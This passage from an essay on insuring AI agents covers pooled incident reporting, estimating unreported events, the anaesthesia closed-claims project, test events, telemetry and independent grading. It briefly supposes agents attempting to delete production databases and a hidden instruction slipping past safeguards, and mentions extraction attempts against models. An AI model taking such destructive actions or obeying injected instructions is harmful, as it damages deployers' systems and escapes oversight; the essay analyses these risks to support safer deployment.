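The simplest solution is to use pooled reports only to set the average price for a class, such as all coding agents with access to production databases. Suppose a class has 1,000 deployments. If a report adds $10,000 to the class's total premiums, the firm that filed it pays $10 of that, so it has almost no financial reason to withhold the report.

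To calculate a rate, the insurer also needs to know how much the agents are used and how many events go unreported. The preliminary list of database fields from Trout and colleagues includes the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss and the root cause, but not the number of tasks or the safeguard that stopped the event.

A second source of records can help estimate how many events go unreported. Suppose deployers in the class report 60 attempted deletions in a year, the AI developer's own records show 50, and 30 appear in both. The deployers therefore reported 30 of the developer's 50, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of the events the developer missed, the real total is about 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100. With the earlier conditional loss probability of 0.005 and a $20 million loss, the expected catastrophe loss is then $10,000 per deployment instead of $6,000. The true figure could be higher,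 because events that are easy to notice tend to appear in both sources. Someone also has to match the two sets of records before removing the names.

Under a class price, careful firms pay for careless ones. Trout and colleagues warn that careful firms may then decline cover and leave the insurer with the worst risks. To illustrate how much safeguards matter even among similar systems, they describe researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable models by different developers and got dramatically different results. Trout argues that crude prices still do some good, because a firm that uses more AI pays more.

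### Why rivals don't share

A class price works better with more data, and no single insurer has much. Sixty insurers with 500 deployment-years each would together have the 30,000 needed to lower the upper limit on a catastrophe to one in 10,000. (They would learn less than this suggests, because their customers use the same few models.)

Suppose ten insurers could each spend $500,000 a year preparing their records for a shared database, and each contribution is worth $100,000 to each of the ten. If all contribute, each gets $1 million of value for $500,000. But an insurer that drops out and can still read the others' records saves $500,000 and loses only the $100,000 its own records were worth to it. Each insurer therefore does best by leaving the work to the others. Sharing also helps rivals identify and poach an insurer's best customers.

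Trout and colleagues say competition is the main obstacle to pooling claims data in the United States, since a federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, already lets insurers do it. Large cyber insurers didn't form a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues hope AI insurers will move sooner because their private data will be out of date within months. This seems only half convincing, because data that goes out of date quickly is also worth less to a pool. Letting only contributors read the database would change the incentives more directly.

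### How anaesthetists pooled their claims

Anesthesiologists had a strong reason to solve this problem. OpenAnesthesia reports that they were 3% of the doctors insured for malpractice but accounted for 11% of the money paid out, and that their insurance was among the most expensive. The American Society of Anesthesiologists says that in 1984 it and the University of Washington began to study closed claims, which are those decided by a court, settled or dropped.

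APSF's *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986), a notice from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes the method. A practising anaesthetist went to the insurer, read each closed file and recorded the clinically important details. The database left out the names of the patient, doctor, hospital and insurer, so nobody could match an entry to its original file. The reviewers were volunteers and the society paid for the project, so insurers had little to do beyond giving access to their files. By the time of APSF's *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel*, about 30 insurers had supplied nearly 3,000 claims.

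Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. They say the project is widely seen as a major cause, but monitoring equipment also improved greatly over those years, so the project can't account for all of the improvement.

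The project avoided the conflict between learning and pricing. The doctor's insurer already knew about the claim, so adding it to the database cost the doctor nothing. Insurers used the pooled claims to learn which practices prevented injuries, then based each doctor's premium on whether the doctor followed them. An AI pool could work the same way. If de-identified reports showed that the worst near misses happened where an agent's login could reach the backups, insurers could discount premiums for any customer that blocked that access. An inspector can check for the block without asking how many near misses the customer has had.

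The project is a poor model for early warning, though. APSF (2001) says that anaesthesia claims took from six months to more than ten years to close, with an average delay of about five years, and that they overrepresented severe injuries. Five years is more than seven development cycles for an AI agent. An AI version would have to collect near misses as they happen, and insurers' files don't contain them.

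### Discounts for reporting and charges for silence

An insurer could get fresher reports by paying for them regardless of what they contain. In the earlier example, a 5% discount for reporting was worth $10,000 a year. But a firm with bad monitoring could file a blank report every month and get the same discount.

An insurer could use test events to prevent customers from hiding near misses. Suppose a customer agrees to let the insurer trigger ten harmless imitations of a destructive command at random times in the year. The customer gets a discount only if it reports at least nine of them. A customer that catches and reports 95% of such events would pass 91% of the time, while one that misses or hides half of them would pass about 1% of the time. Since the customer can't tell the tests from real events, it can't hide real events without risking the discount.

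The policy would also have to bar the insurer from using the count to raise that customer's premium at renewal. Otherwise, the discount could lead customers to report incidents that later make their insurance more expensive. The insurer could still act on what it learns by, for example, requiring a repair within 30 days if a report reveals that a backup has been broken for a month.

Charges for late or missing reports work in the opposite direction, and their effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the insurer checks a sample of logs and would find an unreported precursor one time in five. If reporting an event costs the firm a $10,000 surcharge, the charge for hiding it has to exceed $50,000 to make reporting cheaper on average. If there is no surcharge and a report costs only $500 in staff time, a charge above $2,500 is enough. Insurers can therefore discourage hiding with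 much smaller penalties when honest reports cost firms little.

The reporting deadline should run from when the system logged the event, because firms would have a reason not to look for events if it ran from when somebody noticed them. A firm that keeps no logs can't miss this deadline, so the insurer would also have to require logs.

### Telemetry as a condition of cover

Some insurers may go further and require the data itself. In *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, the British law firm Browne Jacobson expects monitoring to become a minimum requirement, as multi-factor authentication did in cyber insurance. A customer without monitoring might face a higher deductible, a lower limit or a refusal of cover. The monitoring could cover error rates, changes in the system's behaviour, how often a safeguard or a person overrides the agent, and logs of what the agent did.

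Trout and colleagues propose getting much of this information from AI developers and cloud companies, which already hold it. It includes the model version, how often the developer blocks a request, and how often agents move money, run code or change outside systems. This would supply the measure of use that voluntary reports lack. A developer could see an agent ask to delete a database but usually wouldn't know whether the customer's backup worked, so the insurer would still need restore tests.

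Automatically collected data also has the best record so far, as the motor studies showed. But customers still have an incentive to hide risks. They can move their riskiest agents to a system the insurer can't see, or buy from an insurer that asks for less data.

Customers could also object that agent logs contain trade secrets and personal data about people who never agreed to share anything with an insurer. The usual reply is that pricing requires only counts, and Trout and colleagues suggest sending only anonymous totals about what a model produces. Totals are enough for calculating rates, but they don't show why an agent tried to delete something. An insurer could collect totals routinely and ask for an edited transcript only after a serious precursor.

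Security is a harder problem, because a report of a hidden instruction that got past a customer's safeguards could help an attacker. Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues argue that AI incident data is less dangerous to share than cyber data, since a list of wrong medical codes doesn't help an attacker, but this is true only of ordinary mistakes. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which people need to share to learn from them, from security weaknesses, which are risky to share. The insurer could leave the detailed logs with the customer, in storage that the agent can't alter, and inspect them only when it has a reason.

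Cost matters most to small firms. A deployer paying the $12,300 premium from the first example won't spend $15,000 a year on monitoring to please its insurer. Trout and colleagues accept that thorough checks are too laborious for many customers and expect automation and data from developers to make them cheaper. They also argue that close monitoring pays for itself, because the best quarter of cyber insurers pay out, on average, a 29% smaller share of their premiums than the market does. But they define the best quarter as the insurers that pay out the smallest share, so it would have beaten the market even if the differences were luck. Their examples of leading insurers that combine low losses with close monitoring are more relevant, though those insurers may also attract careful customers.

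Finally, telemetry can lead to disputes over claims. Browne Jacobson expects these to involve gaps in logs, ignored alerts and "known issues" visible in the data. They are a risk for the insurer as well as the customer. If the insurer received data in March showing that the customer's backup had failed, it will struggle to argue in June that the customer concealed the fault.

### A grade from an independent body

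Customers might share more with an independent body that doesn't set their premiums. That body could receive the full reports, score them and give the insurer only a grade. American property insurers already use a similar score from the Insurance Services Office, which rates local fire protection from 0 to 105.5 based on fire crews, water supply and emergency communications. A better score brings cheaper insurance. Trout and colleagues would like a comparable score for AI agents.

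Nuclear operators have a closer equivalent. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and pools incident data, and insurers give discounts for good results. But when INPO re-scored precursors from a government study, it rated nearly all of them as less dangerous than the study had, which illustrates the risk of letting an industry score itself.

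American states are starting to write rules for such bodies. CSIS reports that Connecticut will license up to five private verifiers of AI systems from July 2027, and that courts will give their findings a defined weight. A bill in Ohio would bar a verifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they check. It would also presume that a verified company isn't liable for harm of the kind the verifier checked for, unless, for example, the company had concealed a serious risk it discovered afterwards. This protection could be worth far more to a deployer than a 5% discount, and would give it a strong reason to tell the verifier about near misses. But it would leave some victims without compensation, and a firm that expects to escape liability has less reason to be careful.

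If a firm's grade falls as it reports more near misses, the firm still has an incentive to hide them. Suppose a firm with up to five precursors a year gets an A and a firm with six gets a B. A firm that has already reported five then has a reason not to report a sixth. The body would do better to grade things a firm can't improve by withholding reports, such as the results of restore tests, the share of test events the firm caught and how fast it fixed the problems it found. It could use the reported near misses to decide what to test next.

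The insurer would also have to agree in the policy that the grade is enough disclosure. Otherwise a British customer would still owe the insurer a fair presentation of the risk, and the insurer could reduce or refuse a claim because the customer had disclosed a near miss only to the grading body.
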